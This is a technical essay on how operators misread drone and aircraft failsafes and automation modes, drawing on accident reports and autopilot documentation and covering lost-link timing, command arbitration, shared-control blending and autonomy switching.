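A lost link usually unfolds in five steps, and the operator can form a wrong belief at each of them.

| Step | What the vehicle does | What the operator may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Signals stop | Carries on with the last command it received | That the last picture on the screen is current |
| A timer expires | Starts its failsafe, often with a short hover | That the failsafe has not started yet, or that it is already over |
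| The software selects a stored plan | Uses settings that someone entered earlier | That the plan still suits the mission |
| The vehicle carries out the plan | Flies or drives without supervision | That the vehicle is able to do so |
| The link returns | Stays in the failsafe mode or obeys the operator's controls again, depending on the design | That it will do the other |

Suppose a PX4 multicopter is flying away from its pilot at 10 meters per second in Position mode. It is set to treat the pilot's radio as lost after 1 second without a signal, hover for 5 seconds, and then fly home. For the first second, the drone follows the last stick position it received and covers 10 meters before it starts to brake. PX4 estimates stopping distance as the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, so at 5 meters per second squared the drone needs another 10 meters and 2 seconds to stop. Three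 seconds after the last signal, it is hovering 20 meters beyond where the pilot's map still shows it. Six seconds after the last signal, it turns for home.

The map looks the same throughout the outage. If the link comes back after 0.9 seconds, the drone is 9 meters farther on and still in the same mode. After 4 seconds it is hovering, and after 10 seconds it is on its way home. The pilot can predict which of these will happen only by knowing both settings and noticing when the last signal arrived.

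PX4's guide advises keeping the first delay short, because the drone flies on an old command until that delay ends. The hover can be longer on long-range flights, so that a brief interruption does not send the drone home.

Sometimes a lost link doesn't start the failsafe timer. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* warns that some cheap receivers repeat the last stick positions when they lose contact with the pilot's transmitter. The autopilot then cannot detect that the pilot has lost control, and it keeps following those positions. According to ArduPilot's *rover failsafes*, a rover reacts by default after 5 seconds without a message from the ground station, but if no ground station has ever connected, the failsafe stays inactive whatever its settings.

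### The rules in ArduPilot and PX4

Both autopilots let the user configure most failsafe responses, so two drones of the same model can behave differently. The table lists the main options for multicopters.

| Event | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost contact with the pilot's controller | The user chooses between no action, landing and several kinds of return, and can let an automatic mission continue | The drone usually hovers first, then does what the user chose, from holding its position to stopping the motors |
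| Low battery | Two thresholds, with a return at the first and a landing at the second as the suggested setup | A warning, then a return, then an immediate landing as the recommended setup |
| Lost positioning in a manual mode that holds position | Lands by default | Stops holding position and leaves the pilot in control |
| Lost positioning in an automatic mode | Lands by default | Tries to return, then to land, then simply to descend |

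The largest difference is in the third row. When a PX4 drone in Position mode loses its satellite positioning, it switches to Altitude mode if it still has a height estimate. A pilot who misses the change may release the sticks and expect the drone to stay where it is, but the wind can carry it away. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* instead describes a landing in which the pilot still controls roll and pitch while the autopilot controls the descent. The pilot can steer the drone away from a pond but must change mode to keep it in the air.

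ArduPilot also has a failsafe for flying home without a satellite signal. According to ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe*, the drone flies normally for 7 to 10 seconds after losing the signal, then switches to its return mode and estimates its own position. If it has not reached home within a set time, it lands. It keeps flying home even if the satellite signal comes back, so a pilot who sees a healthy position signal may wonder why the drone is still returning.

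Battery failsafes can mislead operators in a similar way. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* bases its two thresholds on voltage or remaining capacity. PX4 can also start a return when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home, so a distant drone turns back earlier. For a battery that PX4 measures itself, estimating the remaining flight time requires a capacity setting that is blank by default. Without the estimate, this rule never triggers and PX4 gives no warning. An operator could expect the drone to turn back in time when only the fixed battery levels protect it.

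A geofence failsafe on PX4 can warn the pilot, make the drone hold, return or land, or shut it down. It acts only once the drone is outside the fence. PX4's developers are adding an inner boundary with a milder response for places where the drone must not cross the outer one. A hold at the inner boundary also gives the pilot a chance to take over before a harsher rule applies, a chance the pilot in the T150 geofence accident did not have.

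When two failsafes apply at once, PX4 takes the more severe action. It ranks the actions in a fixed order of increasing severity: warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors, and shut down all control, which may release a parachute. Suppose a drone is set to return if it loses the link to the pilot's controller and to land if it loses the link to the ground station. If both links fail, the drone lands where it is. A pilot who remembers only the first setting will wait for it at the home point.

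The fixed order makes PX4 predictable, but it cannot account for what is below the vehicle, so landing ranks above returning even over water. ArduPilot relies more on exceptions, such as options to continue an automatic mission after losing the pilot's radio or to finish a landing already begun. These can suit a particular mission better, but the operator must remember which ones are on.

Failsafes can also interfere with each other in ways their developers did not expect. In a forum thread titled *Rover GCS Failsafe*, a user reported that a rover with no hand controller had started up with its hand-controller failsafe already active, which stopped the ground-station failsafe from working properly. A developer called the interference slightly surprising and added it to a list of issues to fix. Another participant pointed out that the manual already included an instruction to disable the hand-controller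 failsafe in this setup. ArduPilot's radio guide advises against setting up a receiver to select the return mode by itself when it loses contact. The drone would fly home, but the autopilot would not detect the lost link, and the false mode command could override a low-battery failsafe.

### A return that could not get home

A failsafe may start correctly and still fail, as one did on a police drone over Poole, England, on November 19, 2020. The drone, a DJI Matrice M210, was designed to fly home if it lost its link and to land by itself if its battery ran low. The pilot had also set a maximum distance of 500 meters, which the drone should not have been able to exceed (AAIB, *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1*, 2022).

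| Time after takeoff | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 seconds | One of the two batteries lost its connection at a height of 81 meters |
| 48 seconds | The wind reached 22 mph, with the drone 181 meters from the pilot, and a message advised caution |
| 1 minute 11 seconds | The wind reached the manufacturer's limit of 27 mph, but the message stayed the same |
| 6 minutes 37 seconds | The drone was 552 meters away and drifting downwind at 7 mph with the sticks centered |
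| 7 minutes | It entered its return mode at 633 meters but made no progress |
| 8 minutes 28 seconds | It lost its link at 806 meters |
| 10 minutes 5 seconds | It began to land by itself, with the working battery at 23 percent |
| 11 minutes 17 seconds | Its motors stopped after it had hit the wall of a house and come down on a balcony |

Losing the link changed little because the drone was already trying to return home, as its lost-link failsafe would have made it do. It could not get home because the disconnected battery had triggered a limit on how far it could tilt. A multicopter tilts to move forward, so lowering the limit from the normal 25 degrees to about 15 reduced its top speed. In the 88 seconds after it first entered return mode, the drone moved 173 meters farther from home.

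The limit was a hidden mode in Joshi and colleagues' sense, and the user manual did not mention it either. The drone's own estimate of its total charge fell from 97 to 48 percent. The link was still working, but the pilot's screen showed only the charge of each battery, and the reading for the disconnected one stayed at an outdated 97 percent for the rest of the flight.

The police force's emergency procedure told pilots to consider Sport mode in a strong wind. The pilot knew which modes he was choosing but overestimated what they could do. He expected Sport mode to give a top speed of 51 mph, but with two cameras fitted the limit was about 40 mph, and the hidden tilt limit still applied. Switching to Sport mode also canceled the return, and he could not restart it.

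According to the AAIB's analysis, reprinted in CHIRP's *Know your drone*, the drone would not have drifted away if it could have reached 38 mph. The wind mostly varied between 25 and 35 mph. The AAIB recommended a message telling pilots to land when the wind exceeds the limit, an audible alert for safety messages, and an explanation of the tilt limit in the manual.

In high wind, it is better to tell the pilot to land than to return, because a drone that cannot fly against the wind can still descend. PX4 lets users set either response, but by default it does neither.

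The pilot could not have relied on eyesight instead of the screen. The AAIB calculated that at 500 meters the drone looked about as large as a 0.4 by 0.3 millimeter speck on a page at reading distance. The police force accepted that its pilots could not see which way the drone was facing at that distance. It has since trained them to bring a drone back from that far away without the video or data.

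### A crew that cut the link on purpose

On April 25, 2006, a crew in Arizona lost a Predator B drone on a night patrol of the Mexican border after relying on a failsafe that the aircraft could no longer perform. NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) and *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describe how the accident happened.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Each had a lever whose middle position locked the camera's iris when the console was operating the camera, but shut off the engine's fuel when it was flying the aircraft.

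When the first console froze, the pilot decided to fly from the second. The checklist required him to match the two consoles' levers before switching, but he was in a hurry and did not use it. At 3:32:57 a.m., he transferred control with the second console's lever in its usual middle position. The fuel valve closed, and an engine warning appeared four seconds later.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display was not set up to show engine data, and the warning shared a screen with many others. An alarm also sounded, but it used the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had been lost.

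The crew could not tell whether the second console had also frozen, so they switched off the ground transmitter. They expected this to trigger the lost-link plan, in which the aircraft would climb to 15,000 feet and follow a stored route until someone regained contact. The telemetry ended at 3:35:03, about two minutes after the transfer. The aircraft began its lost-link route, but without an engine it could only descend. It soon dropped below the ground antenna's line of sight and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring no one.

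The other safeguards also depended on the engine. Once it stopped, the aircraft ran on its battery and switched off equipment to save power, including the satellite link that the automatic restart system needed. The aircraft's software also could not reopen the fuel valve by itself.

The NTSB found that the second console had not frozen. If the pilot had quickly recognized the engine failure, he should have been able to restart the engine. Cutting the link therefore removed the crew's best chance of saving the aircraft.

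The stored plan was also out of date. The pilot who set up the mission had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, which suited the area around the airfield. Nobody raised it when the aircraft moved to its patrol area, where it was supposed to stay between 14,000 and 16,000 feet. According to the NTSB, an aircraft already above its lost-link altitude skips the initial climb and heads for a point at the stored altitude. Even with its engine running, the Predator would probably have first descended out of its reserved airspace instead of holding 15,000 feet. The NTSB found that pilots did not know what path the aircraft would initially take after losing its link.

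*Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, describes the mismatched levers as mode confusion. The label fits only loosely, because the pilot knew that the second console would be flying the aircraft but had not checked what its lever would do then. Carrigan and colleagues also write that the crew believed the aircraft was following its lost-link plan, holding altitude and circling. The aircraft was in lost-link mode, but the crew was mistaken about what it could do in that mode, and a display reading "lost link" would have confirmed their belief.

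The investigators disagree about where the main fault lay. The NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, who was supposed to be in the room because the pilot had not finished his training. Carrigan and colleagues put more weight on the design and on the organizations involved. An earlier incident supports their view. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft stopped in the same way after its Coast Guard crew switched positions, though that crew restarted it. Unlike the pilot's incomplete training, the lever's two functions can explain both events.

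Carrigan and colleagues recommended that the software refuse a transfer when the levers do not match. The manufacturer had already proposed a similar change, but the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge it. Carrigan and colleagues also proposed raising the lost-link altitude automatically as the aircraft flies farther from its airfield. This would be safer than adding another reminder, because an outdated altitude setting does no harm until the link fails, and by then nobody can correct it over that link.

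### What air traffic controllers expect

Controllers, like the crew, misunderstood what the Predator was doing. They expected it to follow the route it had flown after earlier link losses, at 15,000 feet, but the operator had changed the lost-link routes without telling them. They could no longer identify the aircraft or read its altitude because it had switched off its transponder to save power. The pilot told them about the lost link but not that the aircraft had descended below its reserved airspace.

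Thompson and colleagues tested how much time controllers need in such a situation. In their simulation, an uncrewed aircraft lost its link and its transponder sent 7400, a code for that event. The researchers varied two delays:

- Controllers received the aircraft's planned route either 1 or 4 minutes after the code appeared.
- The aircraft made its first turn either 2 or 4 minutes after they received the route.

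They received the route on paper from a manager, by voice from the aircraft's pilot, or automatically on their workstation.

The controllers said they could wait 4 minutes for the route but preferred to have it after 1 minute. They wanted at least 4 minutes between receiving it and the first turn. When they had only 2 minutes, many had not finished entering the new route before the aircraft began to turn. They strongly preferred to receive the route automatically.

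Thompson and colleagues recommend giving controllers the route within 2 minutes and delaying the first turn for at least 4 minutes after that. The 4-minute delay has better support, because the late entries are evidence that time was short. The 2-minute limit lies between the two delays they tested and is based more on what controllers said they preferred.

The Nogales flight would have failed this standard because the Predator's lost-link program normally began with an immediate turn to a preset heading, which leaves controllers no time, and because a transponder without power cannot send a code. The recommended slow, predictable failsafe may also conflict with the vehicle's needs. For example, an aircraft heading toward a mountain or the edge of its permitted area may not be able to fly straight for 4 minutes.

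### When every boat stops

An idle boat can still be a hazard, even though stopping seems to be a safer option. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when they rejected inputs and automatically idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post drawing on The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), recounts that the idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel worked through the night and were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m.

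Idling is a typical failsafe when a boat loses its link, but the boat's software may also reject a command that it receives. An operator on shore could struggle to tell the two apart, since the boat does not respond in either case. Moving the antenna or waiting for a better signal may fix a lost link, but it will not help if the software is rejecting valid commands.

The boats were running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The sailors' warning suggests a problem with settings the boats shared, which would explain why they stopped together.

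Stopping is a reasonable failsafe for one boat in open water with a towboat nearby. But when many boats stop at once, they become obstacles, and the crew is unlikely to have enough towboats for them all. Testing the failsafe on one vehicle will not reveal this problem.

Stopping a boat can itself create a hazard. Reuters reported that in a separate Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Even if the stall was a failsafe, stopping was safe only if the second boat could detect the first and steer around it.

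Quieter failsafes also carry risk. PX4 has an option for operators who fly several drones from one ground station. With it enabled, a drone that loses its connection to the pilot's controller in a manual mode switches to Hold without entering a failsafe state or issuing an alarming notification. The operator avoids a burst of alarms, but the drone looks exactly as it would if the operator had told it to stop.

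### Who is in control when the link returns

Regaining the link can be more dangerous than losing it. On August 22, 2023, a US Air Force pilot was landing an MQ-9A, the military version of the Predator B, at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. The Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes the sequence of events.

| Seconds from the loss of the uplink | Event |
|---|---|
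| −3 | The aircraft touched down, and the pilot moved the throttle to idle |
| 0 | The uplink failed, and the aircraft went to full power to take off again |
| 9 | It left the runway |
| 15 | The uplink returned, and the engine followed the pilot's throttle back to idle |
| 19 | The aircraft stalled |
| 26 | The pilot pushed the throttle fully forward and pitched the nose up steeply |
| 30 | The aircraft hit the runway |

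The failsafe worked as designed. It flew the aircraft away from the ground and would then have taken it to a safe altitude. The aircraft crashed because control returned to the pilot automatically while his throttle was still set for landing. A leftover throttle setting also surprised the T150's pilot, but he had chosen when to take control.

Crews had a procedure for this. Within 15 seconds, the pilot was supposed to either move the throttle to match what the lost-link program was doing or switch off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would stay under automatic control. A beep, a red warning and a change in the camera picture all signaled the lost uplink.

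The investigation board concluded that the crew had overlooked these warnings, using a category for people who correctly understand a warning but set it aside to deal with something more urgent. However, the same report states, based on recordings of the crew, that they recognized the aircraft was taking off again but did not know it had entered its lost-link program. If so, they had not understood the warnings. This mattered because being in that program determined what would happen when the link came back.

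ArduPilot follows the opposite rule. If a drone switches to its return mode after losing the pilot's radio, it stays in that mode when contact returns. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* describes the same rule for the ground station. The rule prevents an old stick position from taking effect without warning, but it can confuse the pilot in a different way, because the mode switch may still point to Loiter while the drone is flying home. To regain control in Loiter, the pilot has to move the switch to another position and then back. A pilot who does not know this may think the link is still down.

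Staying in the failsafe mode only postpones the danger of a badly placed throttle until the pilot deliberately takes over, when there is more reason to check the controls.

A link can also be partly lost, which neither rule covers. On August 6, 2021, a pilot's workstation locked up during a flight of an RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, near Grand Forks, North Dakota. According to the Air Force findings that CHIRP reprints, the aircraft headed back to base on its stored route but did not begin the planned descent, because the pilot had not disconnected the frozen workstation's control link. It arrived too high and started a second approach. A crew at another station then took control and gave it an altitude command instead of a new route. The crew did not notice that this left it about 4,000 feet too high again. It overshot the runway and crashed in a field.

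Cutting the link was therefore wrong at Nogales, required at Grand Forks and one of two correct actions at Kanoya. In each case the right choice depended on what the vehicle could still do by itself and what commands the ground station controls were sending. A crew with a frozen or confusing display may be unable to determine either in time, so a general rule such as "if in doubt, let the failsafe take over" is unreliable.

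The lockout that Carrigan and colleagues proposed for switching consoles could also help when a link returns. The aircraft at Kanoya could have continued its climb until the pilot's throttle roughly matched the engine's setting, with a message explaining why it was not yet responding. The lockout would need an override, because a pilot may have to take control immediately if a failsafe is flying the vehicle into danger.

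## How operator and machine commands are combined

When the radio link returned at Kanoya, the engine immediately followed the pilot's throttle instead of the failsafe program. Any vehicle that takes commands from both an operator and its own software needs a rule, called arbitration, for what to do when the two differ. This rule also affects how well an operator can tell whether the software is in control by watching the vehicle move.

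Suppose a drone is flying forward at 2 meters per second toward a tree 6 meters away. To miss the tree, it has to move at least 2 meters to one side within 3 seconds. The operator steers left at 1 meter per second while the software steers right at the same speed. Either command alone would move the drone 3 meters sideways, which is enough.

| Rule | What the drone does | What the operator can infer |
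|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Goes left or right, depending on whose commands rank higher | Who is in control, if they know the ranking and which sources are active |
| Latest command wins | Follows the command that arrived last | Who is in control, if they know when the other side last sent a command |
| Takeover by stick | Goes right until the operator moves the stick far enough, then left | That they have control, once the drone follows the stick |
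| Weighted blending | Takes a path between the two, possibly straight ahead | Very little from the motion alone |
| Forces on the stick | Follows the stick, which the operator and a motor are both pushing | That the software disagrees and in which direction, but not why |

### Fixed priority and the latest command

Fixed priority is the easiest rule to learn. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* describes a mode in which a separate computer sends the drone its movement commands and the pilot's controller can only change the mode. The drone would pass the tree on the right however hard the operator pushed left, and an operator who knows the rule can infer this from the mode's name.

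The ranking can favor the operator in some cases and the machine in others. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, list both an operator's order that takes priority over the machine's plan and a machine's action that takes priority over the operator's. They criticize most earlier studies for having the machine accept the operator's commands unchecked, even though operators make mistakes too. If a failsafe outranks the operator but the route planner does not, the operator has to know which of the two is steering.

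Safeguarded teleoperation, which Chiou and colleagues class as a form of shared control, is a kind of conditional priority that avoids some of this difficulty. The operator drives, and the software intervenes only to prevent a collision. It would not intervene at the tree, because going left is safe.

Commands from two people's controllers can also conflict. With a single controller connected, PX4 by default uses the first valid source it detects until the vehicle restarts. With several connected, a setting determines which one is active. Someone who tries to steer with an inactive controller will get no response and could easily conclude that the software has overruled them. On ArduPilot, a joystick at the ground station can override the pilot's handheld controller, and the pilot regains control only when the joystick stops sending commands.

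Obeying the most recent command works for commands that people send occasionally, such as a mode change or a new waypoint, but it works badly for steering. A control stick and a route planner may each send many commands a second. If one steered left and the other right, the drone would switch between them so quickly that they would roughly cancel out.

### Taking over by moving the stick

PX4's stick override lets the operator take control by moving the stick quickly, which switches the drone to Position mode and is faster than finding the mode switch. At the tree, a sharp push to the left would take the drone around the left side. A gentle push might not trigger the override, in which case the drone would continue to the right.

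The override does not work in all of these situations:

- Someone has turned it off in the settings.
- The vehicle is flying as a fixed-wing aircraft. The override works only on multicopters and on convertible aircraft flying as multicopters.
- The drone is responding to a critically low battery.
- The drone is in the short hover that comes before most failsafe actions.
- The drone is in Offboard mode, unless someone has turned on a separate option for it.

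The operator can easily recognize a successful override, because the mode annunciator changes to Position and the drone follows the stick. If the override fails, the operator sees only that the drone has not responded, which could also mean that the push was too gentle or that the link has dropped. Good designs might therefore display a message when the autopilot receives a strong stick movement and ignores it.

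### Blending the two commands

In shared control, the operator's and the machine's inputs act on the same motion at the same time. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many earlier systems fit one general rule:

command = (1 − a) × operator input + a × machine prediction

The prediction is the movement that the machine calculates would take the robot toward the operator's inferred goal. The weight *a* ranges from 0, where the operator has full control, to 1, where the machine does.

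In the tree example, movement to the left is negative and movement to the right is positive. With equal weights, the sideways command is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, and the drone flies straight into the trunk. If the rightward command has weight *a* and the leftward command has weight 1 − *a*, the sideways speed is 2*a* − 1. The drone needs at least two thirds of a meter per second in either direction to clear the tree, so any constant weight between one sixth and five sixths leads to a collision, even though both commands were safe.

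Letting go of the stick would not save the drone either, because the equal blend would then move it right at only half a meter per second, or 1.5 meters in the time available. The operator would have to steer right as well, and so would need to know which way the software was steering.

An operator cannot tell from the drone's motion alone how the commands are weighted. If the operator pushes left and the drone flies straight on, the system may be blending that command equally with a software command to steer right. The drone would also fly straight on if *a* were 1, giving the software full control, and the software had not detected the tree. Steering right would help only in the first case, because the operator's input has no effect in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the operator needs to know either the weight or the software's command.

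The example depends on a wrong prediction, since software that had interpreted the operator's push correctly would also have steered left. Dragan and Srinivasa propose basing the weight on the software's confidence in its prediction. If the operator keeps pushing left, that confidence should fall and the operator's share of control should grow. Whether this happens within 3 seconds depends on how quickly the software revises its prediction.

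### Timid and aggressive assistance

In a user study, Dragan and Srinivasa tested two ways of setting the weight. Timid assistance leaves most of the control with the user unless the robot is confident, while aggressive assistance lets the robot take over on weaker evidence. They also varied the difficulty of the task and whether the robot had predicted the user's goal correctly.

In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that aggressive assistance was more efficient when the robot was right, but users could correct its mistakes much more easily when assistance was timid. On easy tasks, users were split over which they preferred, depending on how much they wanted to stay in control. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user.

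This advice is sensible for performance, which the study measured along with preferences, but it could make mode awareness harder. If the weight keeps changing, the same push on the stick has a different effect from one moment to the next, as it would after a mode change. Here, though, the "modes" form a continuous range and have no names for an annunciator to display. Dragan and Srinivasa themselves list legibility, meaning how easily a person can read the robot's behavior, among the open challenges.

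In 2026, engineers still typically specify a shared-control system by how the operator gives input, what the robot does by itself and which arbitration law combines the two. Several methods since the original study have changed the arbitration law. In *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, Bowman and Zhang set a separate weight for each of the six ways a robot hand can move and turn, because a single weight can give the robot too much control over some movements and too little over others. This should help when the operator is good at positioning the hand but poor at rotating it. It also means that the division of control between operator and robot can differ across all six at once.

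*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (Maeda, 2022) combines operator and machine commands without explicit weights. The method treats the operator's input as a disturbance that pushes the robot off its planned movement. As the robot recovers toward the plan, its motion reflects both the input and the plan. The method is fast enough to run many plans at once, one for each guess about what the operator intends. However, it never calculates the operator's share of control, so a display could not simply show it.

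### Forces felt through the controls

A motor in the control stick can let the operator feel what the software is commanding. The motor pushes the stick toward the commanded position, the operator can yield or resist, and the vehicle follows the stick's final position. If the operator pushed left and the motor pushed right equally hard as a drone approached a tree, the stick would stay in the middle and the drone would still hit the trunk, but the operator would feel the push to the right.

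Airliner throttle levers can give a similar cue, because the automatic throttle moves them. A copilot felt this while landing a Boeing 747-400 in Tahiti in September 1993, according to the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents, France's accident investigator. The automation had started to break off the landing, as its active mode required at that point, and was increasing thrust. The copilot pulled the levers back to idle and held them there. He felt them "pulling forward" and tried to disconnect the automatic throttle, but could not find the button.

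The captain, who was not holding the levers, commented on the excessive speed. The copilot gave a confused reply that did not mention the levers. About two seconds before touchdown, one lever slipped out of the copilot's hand and its engine went to full forward thrust. The crew did not notice this until the aircraft had stopped in the lagoon beside the runway. Nobody was hurt.

The copilot could tell from the force that the automation was opposing him, but not why or how to stop it. The captain learned nothing from it. The operator of a remote vehicle with a spring-centered stick would not get even this cue, since the stick feels the same whatever the vehicle is doing.

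### Commands that oppose each other through different surfaces

Blending usually combines commands before they reach the motors or control surfaces. On some Airbus airliners, the pilot's and the autopilot's commands could instead move different surfaces and work against each other. Their tails have a horizontal stabilizer, a small wing that can tilt as a whole, with elevators hinged to its rear edge. The pilot's control column moves the elevators. The autopilot can move both the elevators and the stabilizer, and it uses the stabilizer to keep the aircraft in balance.

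On an A300-600 of the kind that crashed at Nagoya, the effect of pushing the column forward depended on the autopilot's mode:

| Autopilot mode | Effect of the push |
|---|---|
| Capturing the descent path to the runway | Moves the elevators while the push lasts, after which the autopilot resumes |
| Most other modes | Disconnects the autopilot if the force exceeds about 15 kilograms |
| Go-around (breaking off a landing) and the last part of an automatic landing | Moves the elevators nose-down, but the autopilot stays on and tilts the stabilizer nose-up |

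The behavior in the last row was a side effect of a safety feature. Airbus let pilots overpower the autopilot in case it malfunctioned, but overpowering the autopilot did not cancel its commands to the stabilizer. The stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, so it has more effect per degree of movement.

### Interflug at Moscow, 1991

On February 11, 1991, air traffic control told the crew of an Interflug A310 approaching Moscow on autopilot to go around. The aircraft was light and climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the column forward to lower the nose. The autopilot tilted the stabilizer the other way to maintain the climb. The elevators reached 14 degrees nose-down and the stabilizer 12 degrees nose-up. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese report on the Nagoya crash, summarizes these findings by German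 investigators.

The autopilot then automatically switched to the mode that captures the selected altitude. The pilot was still pushing the column, which disconnects the autopilot in that mode. The stabilizer stayed where the autopilot had left it, and the engines were still producing high thrust. The nose rose to 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft repeatedly stalled, dived and climbed. The crew regained control after they reduced thrust and unintentionally activated the electric trim, which moves the stabilizer.

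According to the German account, the crew believed throughout that the autopilot was still on. The NTSB (1994) writes that they apparently did not realize they had been resisting it. Both could be true if the pilots first failed to notice that the autopilot was counteracting their inputs, and then failed to notice that it had disconnected.

### China Airlines 140 at Nagoya, 1994

On April 26, 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an A300-600, was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the final 100 seconds from the flight recorders.

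| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, and thrust increased |
| 13 | Both autopilots came on, in go-around mode, while he was pushing the control wheel forward to get back down to the approach path |
| 15–32 | The stabilizer moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit |
| 44 | The first officer disconnected the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where it was |
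| 46 | He told the captain, "I still cannot push it down" |
| 52 | An automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further |
| 58 | The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward |
| 66 | He gave up the landing and added thrust |
| 81 | The nose reached about 53 degrees above the horizon |
| 100 | The aircraft hit the ground |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

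The captain had seen that the aircraft was in go-around mode and told the first officer so at 25 seconds and again at 40. The Commission infers that the crew tried to leave the mode by pressing the button for landing mode, which could not cancel a go-around directly. They did not know how to leave go-around mode or what the autopilot would do if they pushed against it.

Investigators could not determine who had engaged the autopilots or why. The captain may not have known they were on, or may have thought the first officer could safely overpower them. The Commission points out that pushing the wheel helped the autopilot while it was capturing the approach path, so the crew may have assumed this worked in every phase.

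As in Tahiti, only the person holding the controls got the clearest cue. The first officer must have felt unusually strong resistance in the wheel, but he did not tell the captain, who kept telling him to push. He also pressed the trim switch several times, apparently to reduce the force, but the switch did nothing in go-around mode.

The crew got no warning that the two inputs conflicted. Airbus had originally designed an alarm to sound when the stabilizer moved, including under autopilot. After the UK regulator asked for less of this noise during automatic landings, Airbus disabled the alarm for all flight with the autopilot in command.

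### Disconnecting soon enough

Airbus had already recommended a partial remedy in June 1993, after similar incidents in 1985, in 1989 and at Moscow. It was a software change that let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines planned to make the change when the computers next needed repair but, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, had not done so on this aircraft. The French authorities made the change mandatory only after the crash. The Commission thought it would have prevented the dangerous stabilizer position.

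The NTSB wanted a disconnection that worked at any height, because it feared the stabilizer could still reach its limit below 400 feet. Airbus argued that pilots would need only slight inputs below that height. The NTSB also asked for an alert whenever the stabilizer moved, and noted that Boeing and Douglas aircraft had several such protections. The Bureau Enquetes-Accidents recommended that the pilot always keep priority over the automation, either by disconnecting the automation or by clearly announcing the conflict.

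The timing of a disconnection is important. At Moscow, the pilot's push disconnected the autopilot only after the stabilizer had moved. The pilot then had sole authority over an aircraft that was badly out of balance, with no clear sign of the cause. A takeover rule for a drone should likewise cover what the software has already set, such as the throttle or the tilt of a camera. It could require the software to restore a neutral setting, or at least to show the operator the current one.

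### Smooth blending or a clear switch

Blending can avoid the abrupt change that makes a takeover dangerous. At Kanoya, for example, the software could have moved from the failsafe's throttle setting to the pilot's over several seconds, giving the crew time to notice. During those seconds, however, neither side would have full control, and an annunciator that can display only "manual" or "automatic" would be wrong either way. Chiou and colleagues observe that in most shared-control systems the operator cannot control how the software blends the inputs.

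People can learn to recognize assistance over time. Aronson and Short (2024) had participants steer a ball on a computer screen to pop bubbles, under different kinds of assistance. They noticed that the assistance had changed and learned to adapt their steering to score more points. This is evidence that blending is not always invisible. But noticing a change over a period of play is easier than working out whether the operator or the machine caused a particular swerve when a tree is 3 seconds away.

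Whether software should blend the two commands or choose one probably depends on how they differ. If an operator and a robot arm are reaching for the same cup along slightly different paths, the average is likely to be a good path too, and it matters little who contributed what. If they are reaching for different cups, or if an operator and a mobile robot are steering around opposite sides of a tree, the average may be worse than either command. Software could blend similar commands, but choose between incompatible ones and tell the operator which it chose. The threshold between blending and choosing would need some margin, or small stick movements could make control switch back and forth.

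## When operator and machine take control back from each other

Giving control to one side at a time avoids the ambiguity of blended commands. But in mixed-initiative control, the operator and the software can each undo the other's change of autonomy level. Chiou and colleagues encountered this problem with a ground robot that has two levels. In teleoperation, the operator drives with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicks a place on the map and the robot drives there. The operator changes the level with a button, and a program called the switcher can also change it in either direction.

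### How the switcher works

The switcher detects slow progress. A planning program calculates how fast the robot would be moving toward its goal if the map were complete and the sensors were perfect. Subtracting the robot's actual speed gives an error:

e(t) = ideal speed − actual speed

A robot may slow down briefly for good reasons, so the switcher uses a running average:

E(t) = 0.06 e(t) + 0.94 E(t − 1)

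Each new reading contributes 6 percent of the new average, and the previous average contributes 94 percent. When E becomes large, the switcher changes the autonomy level. It gives control to the autonomous driving software if the operator is slow and returns control to the operator if the software is slow.

The first version changed level when E passed 0.07 meters per second. When the robot stands still, the error is at its maximum of 0.1, and if E starts at zero, its value after n samples is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ). E is 0.069 after 19 samples and 0.071 after 20, so the switch comes at the 20th sample. A stop of five samples raises E only to 0.027, which is too low to trigger a switch. A constant error of 0.07 or less never triggers one.

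Chiou and colleagues chose the values 0.06 and 0.07 by replaying recordings of people who had changed levels themselves. They searched for the values that best reproduced the timing of those changes, with a penalty for every extra switch. In a pilot test, however, the switcher changed levels so often that it was intrusive and impractical.

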